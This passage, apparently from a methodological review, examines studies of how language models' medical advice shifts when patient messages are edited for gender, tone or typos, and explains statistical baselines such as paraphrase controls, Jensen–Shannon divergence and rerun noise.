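They also removed all signs of gender, asked each model to guess the patient's gender, and found similar gaps between the patients a model guessed were women and those it guessed were men. The most accurate model was right only 55% of the time, so these groups were only weakly related to the patients' real gender and may have been more closely related to illness. In the cancer cases, GPT-4 recommended urgent action for none of the patients it guessed were women.

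In a separate test, the models had to name the diagnosis in 1,333 exam cases. Seven of the edits lowered accuracy by about 7 points on average, whether the model read the case as a vignette, questioned a simulated patient or read a summary of the conversation. Accuracy fell by 7.5 points on the plain vignettes and 7.6 in the longer conversations, so the difference from the results on patient messages probably comes from the task or the cases. Gourabathina and colleagues conclude instead that conversation makes the problem worse.

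### MedPerturb and its human readers

A changed answer is hard to judge when nobody knows the right one. Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues therefore asked people the same three questions for *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025). They used 50 Reddit posts and 50 cancer cases, each in its original form and in four edited versions (gender swapped, gender removed, uncertain language and colourful language). They added 100 exam cases in three formats: the original vignette, a conversation between two copies of GPT-4 playing doctor and patient, and GPT-4's summary of that conversation.

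Four models answered three questions about each of the 800 texts in three runs, giving 28,800 answers. Three people also answered each question, giving another 7,200. No person read two versions of the same case, so a difference in people's answers between versions could come from the readers as well as the edit.

The readers were 36 American medical students, about a third of them in their first or second year. They agreed with one another only modestly, with a Fleiss' kappa between 0.2 and 0.4, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Their answers are useful for comparison but are not a reliable guide to the correct answer.

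The students recommended self-management more often than the models, by about 37 percentage points. Most of the models almost never recommended it and nearly always recommended a test or referral. Because these rates left little room for change, Gourabathina and colleagues used mutual information to measure how stable the answers were.

### Why mutual information misleads here

Mutual information measures how much a reader's answer to the original text reveals about the answer to the edited one. With P(a, b) for the share of cases that get answer a before the edit and b after it:

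MI = sum over a and b of P(a, b) × ln(P(a, b) ÷ (P(a) × P(b)))

P(a) is the overall share of answer a before the edit, and P(b) is the share of answer b after it. If the two sets of answers are unrelated, MI is zero. The researchers treat a higher value as a sign of more stable decisions. In this invented example, a student and a model each read 100 cases:

| | Student: "yes" after edit | Student: "no" after edit | Model: "yes" after edit | Model: "no" after edit |
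|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" before edit | 40 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| "No" before edit | 10 | 40 | 1 | 97 |

The student changes 20 answers and the model changes two. For the student, MI = 0.80 × ln(0.40 ÷ 0.25) + 0.20 × ln(0.10 ÷ 0.25) = 0.19. For the model, the same calculation gives 0.03, so the student appears far more stable. When almost every answer is "no", knowing the first answer does very little to help predict the second. A model that answered "no" to everything would never change an answer, yet its MI would be 0, the same as for random guessing.

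*Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) describes another weakness of MI. MI measures how strongly two sets of answers are related, but not whether they agree, so a reader who reversed every answer would score as highly as one who changed none. In the paper's reanalysis, only 5 of 120 tests on MedPerturb were significant after allowing for general sensitivity to rewording.

In MedPerturb, the students had a higher MI than the models for nearly all questions and edits. The paper concludes that gender and style affect models more than people. But the models gave nearly constant answers, which could make their MI lower than the students' even if they changed fewer answers.

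Other figures in the paper suggest that the students did respond to style. In the original cancer cases, the majority of students agreed with the majority of models about self-management only 38% of the time, compared with 94% after the colourful edit. Most of the models almost never recommended self-management for these patients, so the change must have come mostly from the students, who went from advising against self-management in roughly 38% of cases to roughly 94%. These figures are hard to reconcile with what Ghassemi, the senior researcher, told MIT News, that models are "fragile to changes that human clinicians are not".

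### When an edit changes more than the tone

The students may have had good reason to change their advice. In one original message, a woman with advanced bowel cancer writes that she feels lightheaded and almost passed out when she got up, and asks what she can do to feel better. In the colourful version, she is also seriously worried about her health and asks whether she should go to the emergency room, which could reasonably make a doctor more concerned.

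The uncertain version changes even more. The patient now thinks she "might have" almost passed out, which weakens the main symptom. She also suggests a diagnosis, low blood pressure, and a home treatment, drinking some water. The message grows from 30 words to 94. Any change in a model's advice could come from the hedging, the new suggestions or the extra length.

Llama-3-8B wrote these edits too, with almost the same instructions as in the earlier study. In MedPerturb, the two tone edits lengthened the average text by 45% to 62%, including the medical records, which should have stayed unchanged. In *The Medium is the Message*, they lengthened it by 4% to 15%, so the problem is probably smaller there.

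The summaries raise a similar difficulty. Students recommended self-management over 30% more often and resources about 20% less often when given a summary instead of the original vignette, while the models' recommendations hardly changed. The researchers suggest that the summaries may have left out or played down important information. Their own example supports this. The summary of a vignette about a 45-year-old man with a rash omits his age, his sex and some physical exam findings. It also adds that he has no known allergies or existing skin conditions, which the vignette never mentioned.

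The students were therefore judging a somewhat different case, so they may have been right to change their advice. The models' stability here is not clearly a strength, because a model that recommends tests for nearly everyone will still recommend them when a summary omits something important.

### A larger comparison with doctors

*Sense and Sensitivity*, the same group's September 2026 study, improves on this design. Ten physicians with an average of 12 years' experience replaced the students, and the five models included GPT-4o and MedGemma 27B. GPT-4o wrote the edits, with instructions to use at most one or two intensifiers or hedges per sentence. One edited sentence was "My arms really sometimes hurt when I sneeze?", which is awkward but adds no new symptom.

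The correct answer to each question was the majority view of three physicians who had read the original text. GPT-4o was right on 91.7% of questions about the original texts, and the physicians averaged 90.5%. The physicians had an advantage because their own votes helped decide the correct answer. Three people answering by coin toss would each agree with their majority 75% of the time. The physicians' average of 90.5% means they split two to one on more than a quarter of the questions.

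The colourful edit lowered accuracy by 10.1 points for GPT-4o and 15.9 points for Qwen2.5-32B, an open model. The models were already more likely than the physicians to recommend unnecessary care, and the edits generally increased this tendency. This conflicts less than it seems to with the headline finding of 2025, that edits reduce the care that models recommend, because those earlier edits shifted self-management advice in both directions about equally.

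Even on the cases where the edit left the physicians' majority view unchanged, GPT-4o lost 3.6 points on average across the four edits and Qwen2.5-32B lost 13.0, while the physicians gained 0.8. The physicians' figure means little because the researchers selected cases where the physicians' answers were stable. The models' losses are better evidence, because most physicians who read those edits saw no reason to change the advice. However, the researchers acknowledge that two texts can lead to the same yes-or-no answer without being medically equivalent.

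Human readers are particularly useful when no answer is certain. If doctors change their advice after an edit, the edit has probably altered the case. If they already disagree about the original description, a model that changes its answer after the edit has moved from one defensible answer to another. That is less worrying than a change on a case where all the doctors agree, though a patient's choice of words still shouldn't determine the advice. Reporting unanimous and split cases separately would show how many of the models' changes occur in each group.

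### Checking the meaning before testing the model

Researchers can also check directly whether an edit preserves the meaning. Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026) did this in *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, a study of reworded exam questions. They started with 200 multiple-choice questions and proceeded in three steps:

1. GPT-4o mini reworded each question in ten ways, for example by expanding abbreviations, replacing medical terms with everyday ones or reframing the question.
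2. Three smaller models judged whether the original implied the new version and the new version implied the original. A rewording passed if at least two models said yes to both, which left 1,776 of 2,000.
3. Two language models and a clinician reviewed the rest, and the clinician reconsidered those that the language models had rejected. This left 1,761.

They then tested 16 open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. The researchers took the option to which each model assigned the highest probability, so there was no random variation between runs.

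On average, a rewording changed 7% to 17% of a model's answers. For 15% to 37% of questions, a model was right on at least one version and wrong on another. These are the MedQA results for four of the models:

| Model | Accuracy on original questions | Answers changed per rewording | Questions with both right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 29% | 11% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 49% | 7% | 18% |
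| Llama 3.1 8B | 66% | 12% | 26% |
| Qwen3 8B Biomedical | 72% | 15% | 37% |

The most accurate model has the highest figure in the last column, and the least accurate has the lowest. A model that is nearly always wrong has few correct answers that can become wrong, and a change from one wrong answer to another doesn't count in that column. Medical training did not consistently make models more stable.

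Reframing the question was among the most disruptive changes. Replacing medical terms with everyday ones also changed many answers, especially on MedQA. This matters because patients mostly use everyday words. Expanding or shortening abbreviations had less effect.

A model's accuracy can stay stable even when rewording changes some of its answers. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) reports a test of four models that answer questions about images of tissue samples. Rewording the questions had no detectable effect on accuracy, but it changed 8% to 23% of the answers.

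### Whether tone should affect the advice

Even a careful edit of tone assumes that a patient's tone contains no medical information. *BayesBench* (2026) instead requires a model to work out a patient's style and correct for it. An anxious patient may exaggerate a mild symptom, while a dismissive one may play down a dangerous one. A good reader would therefore take "a bit of chest pain" more seriously from the dismissive patient. In the test, style is unrelated to the true urgency, so a model should correct for it completely.

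A real patient's tone may carry clinical information. Someone may write in a panic because the pain is unbearable, or hedge because they are confused, and confusion can itself be a symptom, so ignoring tone altogether could be a mistake. The case for requiring identical advice is much stronger for stray spaces or capital letters, though these edits also changed the models' answers.

### From edited messages to real patients

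*The Medium is the Message* added typos and extra spaces to patients' messages to represent people with limited English or little experience with technology, and hedging to represent people with health anxiety. But nobody from these groups wrote the edited messages. The typo edit produced "pastV feWw days", which doesn't look much like a mistake by someone learning English. A learner might choose the wrong word for a symptom or leave out a detail, and either could affect the advice more than a stray letter.

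The researchers acknowledge that they need more natural edits. The Reddit posts are at least real messages, so the models' answers to the unedited posts are some evidence of how they would respond to actual patients. It is less clear that their answers to exam cases are. Gourabathina and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4's accuracy fell from 71% on MedQA questions to 28% on real hospital cases.

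None of these studies followed patients who used a model or measured whether people who write in these ways receive worse advice in practice. In real use, a patient could answer follow-up questions, and a nurse might correct the advice before anyone acted on it. A patient might also trust a bad answer and stay at home. *Sense and Sensitivity* did not test how clinicians and models work together, and its authors warn against treating its results as evidence that a model is ready for use.

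A more realistic experiment could ask people from the groups in question to read about an illness and describe it in their own words, as if they had it. Doctors and models could then give medical advice in response to each description. The illness would stay the same while the language varied naturally, though someone imagining chest pain may write differently from someone who has it.

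## Comparing an edit with harmless rewording

In *Compared to What?*, Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender in 919 exam vignettes, having removed questions in which gender was medically relevant. The swap changed 14.9% of one model's answers. Rewording a sentence in each vignette, with no intended change of meaning, changed 14.1%. A tester who saw only the first figure could easily have reported a gender bias.

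The model was a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 8 billion parameters. The abstract leaves out the result for a larger version with 70 billion, which changed 7.4% of its answers after the gender swap and 6.0% after the rewording. That difference is statistically significant (p = 0.038), so the larger model probably did respond to gender. But one would expect most of those changes from rewording alone.

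### Why an edit never changes only the fact

A tester who changes "man" to "woman" wants to change one fact about the patient, but the edit also changes the wording. If the model's answer changes, the cause could be the new fact, the new wording or both, and the tester can't tell which from the two versions of the vignette alone.

Yang and colleagues connect this to a known problem in research on cause and effect. Researchers can speak of "the effect" of a treatment only if every way of giving it has the same effect. Losing ten kilos, for example, has no single effect on health, because a person might lose them through exercise or through cancer. Likewise, a tester can edit a patient's gender by changing the pronouns, swapping "Mr" for "Mrs" or adding a sentence, and a model may respond differently to each.

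The literature on cause and effect offers three remedies. Testers can define the edit so narrowly that it has only one version, which limits the conclusion to those exact words. They can make the same edit in many wordings and check that the result holds. Or they can compare the edit's average effect with that of a suitable baseline, as Yang and colleagues do. Their main baseline is a paraphrase, which they liken to a placebo.

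A paraphrase is an imperfect placebo. A placebo pill contains everything in the real pill except the drug, but a paraphrase changes different words from the edit. Comparing the two can show whether swapping "man" for "woman" has more effect than a typical rewording of the same size, but not how much of the effect comes from the word "woman" itself.

### How the comparison works

The procedure has five steps:

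1. Make the edit of interest and measure what share of the text's tokens it changes.
2. Have a language model (here GPT-5.2) paraphrase the original, changing about the same share of tokens.
3. Run the tested model on the original, the edited version and the paraphrase. For each patient, measure how far the output moved after the edit and how far it moved after the paraphrase.
4. Subtract the second change from the first, and test whether the average difference across patients is above zero.
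5. Correct for the number of tests. With 12 independent tests at the usual threshold of 0.05, the chance of at least one false alarm is 46% even if no edit has any effect. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, here giving about 0.004.

In one message, a woman says her arms hurt when she sneezes. The gender swap changed one of the message's 58 tokens, and the matching paraphrase replaced "somewhat" with "fairly".

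Matching the paraphrase to the size of the edit matters because models change their answers more often when more of the text is reworded. When Yang and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B whether patients should manage a problem at home, paraphrases that changed 5% of the tokens flipped 6% of the answers, and those that changed 60% flipped 14%. Comparing an edit with a heavier paraphrase would therefore understate the edit's effect, and comparing it with a lighter one would overstate it.

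### Measuring a change that flips no answer

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.95 that a patient should visit a clinic, and an edit lowers it to 0.85. The answer is "yes" both times, so the flip rate doesn't count the change.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) registers it. Let P be the probabilities before the edit, Q the probabilities after it, and M the average of the two:

JSD = ½ × KL(P from M) + ½ × KL(Q from M)

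KL is the divergence used in the tests of vital signs. With logarithms to base 2, JSD runs from 0, for identical probabilities, to 1. In the example, P is 0.95 and 0.05, Q is 0.85 and 0.15, and M is 0.90 and 0.10, so:

JSD = ½ × [0.95 × log₂(0.95 ÷ 0.90) + 0.05 × log₂(0.05 ÷ 0.10)] + ½ × [0.85 × log₂(0.85 ÷ 0.90) + 0.15 × log₂(0.15 ÷ 0.10)] ≈ 0.021

If the paraphrase lowers the probability only to 0.93, its JSD is about 0.001. This patient then contributes 0.021 − 0.001 = 0.020 to the average difference in step 4.

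JSD has no direction, so Yang and colleagues also use a signed regression. It works with log-odds, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), and compares the edit with the baseline for each patient:

log-odds after the edit − log-odds after the paraphrase = β × d + error

d is +1 if the edit turns a man into a woman and −1 if it turns a woman into a man. In the example, the left-hand side is 1.73 − 2.59, or about −0.85 after rounding. Suppose the edit changed this patient from a man to a woman. If a second patient, changed from a woman to a man, has a difference of +0.85, then β is −0.85, and the model is less likely to send women to the clinic. If the second patient's difference is also −0.85, then β is zero, because the odds fell whether the edit made the patient a woman or a man, and gender is not a good explanation for the drop.

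### Checks with an expected result

A test this strict might miss real effects, so Yang and colleagues tried it on cases where they knew roughly what should happen. As a positive control, they swapped the patient's gender and asked the model, "Is this patient male?" The swap flipped 87% of the answers from Llama 3.1 8B and 96% from the 70B version, far more than paraphrasing did. As a negative control, they asked the same question after making the patient one year older. With the 8B model, four of the five measures showed no effect beyond that of paraphrasing, while the fifth, KL, narrowly passed the 0.05 significance threshold (p = 0.046).

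They also looked for a subtler effect in a setting where they expected one. Two Qwen3 models were given short biographies and asked to classify each person as a professor or a nurse. Across 4,472 biographies, swapping the gender changed the 32-billion-parameter model's answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did. The regression showed a consistent bias that this small difference could hide. Describing the person as a woman lowered the odds of "professor" by about 40% (β ≈ −0.5, with a very small p-value).

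Few answers flipped because the model was already very sure of most of them. Its log-odds had a standard deviation of about 15 to 20, so a shift of 0.5 rarely changed the answer. In a smaller set of 1,724 biographies, the 8-billion-parameter model's extra flips were no longer significant, while the regression result was as clear as before.

### The MedPerturb results again

Gourabathina and colleagues concluded from MedPerturb that patients' gender and writing style affect models more than they affect people. Yang and colleagues reran that part of the study with the original 100 messages and cases, two Llama 3.1 models and a paraphrase to match each edit. They tested four edits on three questions, using five measures for each model, for a total of 120 tests.

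Only five tests were significant after correction, all for colourful language on the 8B model. Colourful language changed the answer about managing at home 17 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did. The other four significant tests were JSD and KL on that question and on the question about clinic visits. Because the five measures overlap, counting combinations of edit, question and model may be clearer. By that count, 2 of 24 showed an effect beyond that of rewording.

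The choice of baseline matters a great deal. Yang and colleagues also tried a baseline that added the sentence "A family member came with me to the appointment" to the start of the message. Against this baseline, uncertain and colourful language had significant effects on several questions in both the 8B and 70B models. But those edits rewrote more than half of a typical message, so they were bound to have more effect than one added sentence. The gender edits had no significant effect against either baseline.

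Such long rewrites are hard to match with a paraphrase. For edits that changed more than 20% of the tokens, only 43 of 196 paraphrases came within half a percentage point of the target. The rest changed too little, by an average of 27 points. This shortfall makes the baseline easier to beat, so it can't explain why most edits failed to beat it. It could have helped the colourful-language edit beat the baseline, although half of that edit's paraphrases reached at least 97% of their target.

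A long paraphrase can also change the meaning, which would set the baseline too high. In the message about arm pain, the patient asks only whether she should be worried. In the paraphrase made to match the colourful version, she also asks whether to "consider this urgent" and says the pain is more of an ache than a sharp stab. A doctor might reasonably respond to either addition. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that no rewording of a clinical vignette is guaranteed to preserve its meaning, and that this makes their test conservative.

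The sample is small too. With flip rates around 10% and 100 cases, an edit would need to flip about 12 percentage points more answers than its paraphrase to reach significance, by a rough calculation. JSD and KL can detect smaller effects, as they did for colourful language and clinic visits. But a gender effect large enough to matter to patients could still go undetected here, so the result does not show that gender has no effect on the models' answers.

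### Running the same text twice

A model's answer can change even when the text does not, as in the tests of patients' messages. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, measured this in a clinical agent, a model that works through triage, tests, treatment and documentation in turn. They ran it ten times on each of 16 invented cases. On average, two runs of the same case disagreed on 8.7% of decisions. The rate was 2.2% for sending the patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs, a decision that the prompt did not define. Across six models, the average ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%.

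Setting the randomness to zero eliminated the disagreement in three of the four models run on a local computer. Answers from a model accessed through a company's servers still disagreed 2.3% of the time.

Sensitivity to wording is separate from variation between reruns and can be much larger. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026), whose tests were not medical, found that rewording the prompts moved one small Llama model's scores about 58 times as much as rerunning them. A model that always gives the same answer to the same text may therefore answer a paraphrase differently.

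Yang and colleagues applied both comparisons to MedPerturb. They sampled ten answers to each version of each case and checked whether the edit changed the answers more than rerunning the original would. It did in 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, including every combination with uncertain or colourful language and two with swapped gender, both for the 70B model. In 12 of those 14, the edit changed the answers no more than paraphrasing did.

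The drop from 14 to 2 exaggerates the difference between the two baselines, because the tests differ in other ways. The repeat-run test used sampled answers and checked for any difference between the original and the edited version. The paraphrase test required the edit to have more effect than a paraphrase. It took two of its five measures (JSD and KL) from the model's probabilities and the other three from a majority vote over three answers. Yang and colleagues do not estimate how much each difference contributed.

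### Flip rates and signed averages

Random instability raises the flip rate but mostly cancels out of the average shift. Suppose that 14% of answers flip at random and the edit has no effect. Among 1,000 patients, about 140 answers will flip, roughly 70 in each direction. The two counts will typically differ by about 12, or 1.2% of all patients. Among 10,000 patients, the typical difference is about 37, or 0.4%. As the tester adds patients, the average shift gets closer to zero, but the flip rate stays at 14%.

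A real effect also adds surprisingly little to a flip rate. Bellibatlu and colleagues show that if a model answers "yes" with probability p before the edit and q after it, then:

expected flip rate = average of the two repeat-run flip rates + (q − p)²

Suppose the model answers "yes" to the original with probability p = 0.30 and to the edited version with probability q = 0.40. Two runs of the original then disagree 2 × 0.30 × 0.70 = 42% of the time, and two runs of the edited version disagree 48% of the time, so the average noise is 45%. A run of the original and a run of the edited version disagree 46% of the time. The edit has made "yes" ten percentage points more likely, but the flip rate is only one point above the noise. A flip rate no higher than the noise is therefore weak evidence that an edit has no effect.

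They recommend also testing the direction, by taking only the patients whose answers flipped and checking whether more of them flipped one way than the other. Their simulation of 300 cases shows what this adds:

| Effect of the edit on the chance of "yes" | Flip rate | How often the direction test found an effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.8% | 2.9% |
| 10 points higher for every patient | 12.2% | 94.4% |
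| 10 points higher for half, 10 points lower for the rest | 11.7% | 5.2% |

In the last row, opposite effects cancel out in the average, as they can in partial dependence plots. Testing the direction also takes many cases. With 16 cases, the test detected the effect in the middle row only 0.4% of the time.

The choice between the two kinds of measure also affects what a rewording baseline can show. Suppose an edit raises every patient's predicted risk by 2 points, while a paraphrase raises it by 5 points for half the patients and lowers it by 5 for the rest. The paraphrase changes each patient's prediction more, so the edit would fail a test based on JSD. But only the edit shifts the average prediction, by 2 points.

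Yang and colleagues reanalysed DiscrimEval, a set of mostly non-medical yes-or-no decisions about people. In one of their most striking results, none of the 14 demographic changes had significantly more effect than a paraphrase. This result is weakened because all the tests used measures that ignore direction. Such tests could miss a consistent shift in favour of one group if paraphrases moved the answers just as far in random directions. Describing the person as Black instead of White, for example, raised the 70B Llama model's log-odds of "yes" by 1.00 on average, enough to raise a probability from 50% to 73%. The MedPerturb tests also ignore direction, so they could have missed a small but consistent difference in advice to women and men.

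### Added words that push every patient the same way

Averaging doesn't remove the effect of an added phrase that moves most patients' predictions in the same direction. For example, in their reanalysis of Q-Pain, the set of pain cases, Yang and colleagues reran the original experiment with GPT-2 Large and recorded the probability that it would refuse pain relief. Adding a sentence with no medical information, "This patient record has been reviewed," significantly shifted the average for all eight combinations of race and sex.

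Yang and colleagues compared all 28 pairs of the eight groups and found five significant differences after correction. In three of the five, the model was more likely to refuse Asian men. For four of the five, a paraphrase that changed the same number of tokens also had a significant effect. They conclude that the apparent racial bias may largely be a general sensitivity to wording.

That conclusion goes somewhat further than the evidence. Two effects can both be significant and still differ in size or direction, so the better test is to subtract one from the other. The two comparisons also change different things, since the cases for an Asian man and a Hispanic man use the same template with a different label, name and, where needed, pronouns, while the paraphrase rewords the template itself.

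Yang and colleagues also ran a signed regression for Black and Asian men, each compared with White men. These are the results for GPT-2 Large, where a negative number means that the model was less inclined to treat the group:

| Compared with White men | Against a paraphrase | Against an added sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Black men | +0.117 | +0.034 |
| Asian men | −0.004 | −0.087 |

Only the −0.087 is significant. Changing the baseline moves both rows by 0.083, presumably because the paraphrases and the added sentence shift the model's answers by different amounts. In the biographies, such a shift would cancel out, since half the edits went from male to female and half from female to male. Here every edit starts from a White patient, so the shift remains in the result. The gap between Black and Asian men is 0.121 against either baseline. This suggests comparing two labels directly, in the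 same sentence, is more reliable than comparing either one with a reworded text.

The newer Qwen3 models showed no significant effect of race on treatment in either comparison.

### Which designs are most exposed

The results most open to doubt are flip rates with no baseline, such as the 20.3% of exam answers that changed when Purkayastha and colleagues added a phrase about race and sex. Some of those answers would have changed after any added phrase, and some may have changed even if the model had been rerun on the original text.

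*The Medium is the Message* subtracted the changes between runs, which accounts for randomness but not for the effect of rewording. A tester doesn't need a rewording baseline to show that extra spaces change a model's advice, because the spaces carry no meaning. But to show that a model responds to a patient's uncertainty, the tester needs to know how the model responds to other rewrites of the same length.

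Random instability is much less of a concern in the eating disorder study, because a gap between depression rates of 62% and 24.8%, over thousands of answers, is far too large to arise that way. The labels also all occupied the same place in the header, so the effect of having a header cancels out when they are compared. The particular word could still have an effect, since "Latine" is much rarer than "White" and a model might respond to that rarity.

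Bellibatlu and colleagues propose two controls for this, an irrelevant detail such as eye colour and an invented nationality. In a small pilot, changing the eye colour altered 2 of 24 decisions and the invented nationality altered 1, while repeating the prompt unchanged altered 5. Changing the patient to a Black woman on Medicaid altered 6, which might have looked like bias without the unchanged repeat for comparison. The pilot had only four cases, and one of its prompts had accidentally been reworded, so it illustrates the method but doesn't settle anything about the model.

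Averaging over 9,829 hospital notes also removes most of the random variation, but not a systematic effect of the added words. Van Aken and colleagues added "transgender" to almost every note. If the models tend to predict a lower risk after any unfamiliar word, the average would include that entire effect. Adding an equally rare but irrelevant word in the same place would test this.

Edits that should change the diagnosis need a rewording baseline for a different reason. A model that answers at random will often change its diagnosis after such an edit, which could be mistaken for a response to the new finding. *Position, Not Provenance* (2026), a study of models that read medical images, controls for this by changing one clinical detail in the model's written reasoning for each case and, separately, paraphrasing the reasoning without changing any clinical facts. A model that uses the detail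 should change its answer after the first edit but not after the paraphrase, while one that answers at random will often change its answer after both.

### Making better paraphrases and using them with closed models

Testers can check paraphrases before using them, as Alkaeed and colleagues did with exam questions. PSF-Med, a leaderboard from saillab, ranks medical image models by how often they change a yes-or-no answer about a chest X-ray when the question is reworded. GPT-5-mini screened every pair of questions for whether they meant the same thing, a second model agreed with it on 91.6% to 94.4% of pairs, and clinicians reviewed 1,200 pairs.

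Closed models are harder to test because JSD and the signed regression use the model's probability for each answer, and Yang and colleagues note that some commercial models, such as Claude, do not provide it. A tester can estimate the probability by asking the same question many times, but detecting small shifts takes a lot of runs. For example, ten runs will often all return "yes" when the true probability of "yes" is 0.95, but they will also do so about one time in five when it is 0.85. Asking for a score instead of a yes-or-no answer can reveal smaller changes.

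### Later audits and what a null result can exclude

Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, gave the 50 Q-Pain cases to 14 models, some with more than one reasoning setting, and asked for a pain rating from 0 to 10 and a treatment decision. They also tested these models and three others on six cases of their own. Changing the patient's race or sex altered answers more often than rerunning the same prompt, but only by a median of 0.5 percentage points. None of their 1,386 comparisons with White men was significant after correction across the whole study. Six were significant within a single model setup, all in favour of Black patients.

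They did not include a rewording baseline. This weakens their comparisons less than it would most, because they measured the direction of the change and put every label or name in the same place.

Young and Matthews also worked out how large a difference their results could rule out. An equivalence test checks whether the whole range of plausible values for a difference lies within a margin chosen in advance. For pain ratings on the Q-Pain cases, 237 of 238 differences were within a quarter of a point, which is too small to matter to a patient. For the decision to offer an opioid, the smallest margin that covered every difference was 16 percentage points. In about half of the model setups, White men were offered an opioid at least 95% of the time, which left little room for any other group to have a higher rate. Young and Matthews therefore say that they detected no difference in opioid offers,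 but did not prove that there was none.

Another way to interpret a null result is to plant a difference of known size and see whether the analysis finds it. Vohra and Ravikiran did this in *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), a study of hiring, lending and medical triage that varied only the person's name. None of their 36 main comparisons was significant. When they added an artificial difference of 0.50 to the triage rankings, their analysis recovered 0.48. When they added 0.10, it recovered 0.08, which was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

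They wanted to know whether the models would penalise some groups by 0.067 ranking positions, as an earlier study of charitable aid had found. For hiring, they collected enough extra data to rule out a penalty that large. For triage, they could rule out only penalties above 0.232 positions, more than three times the size they were looking for.

Their work also shows that a rewording baseline can mislead if the groups are compared on different applications. When they reworded the instructions for the hiring task, the difference between Black and White applicants seemed to change by 0.32 points. They then noticed that the two groups' names had appeared on different applications in that part of the study. When they compared the same applications, the change was 0.01.
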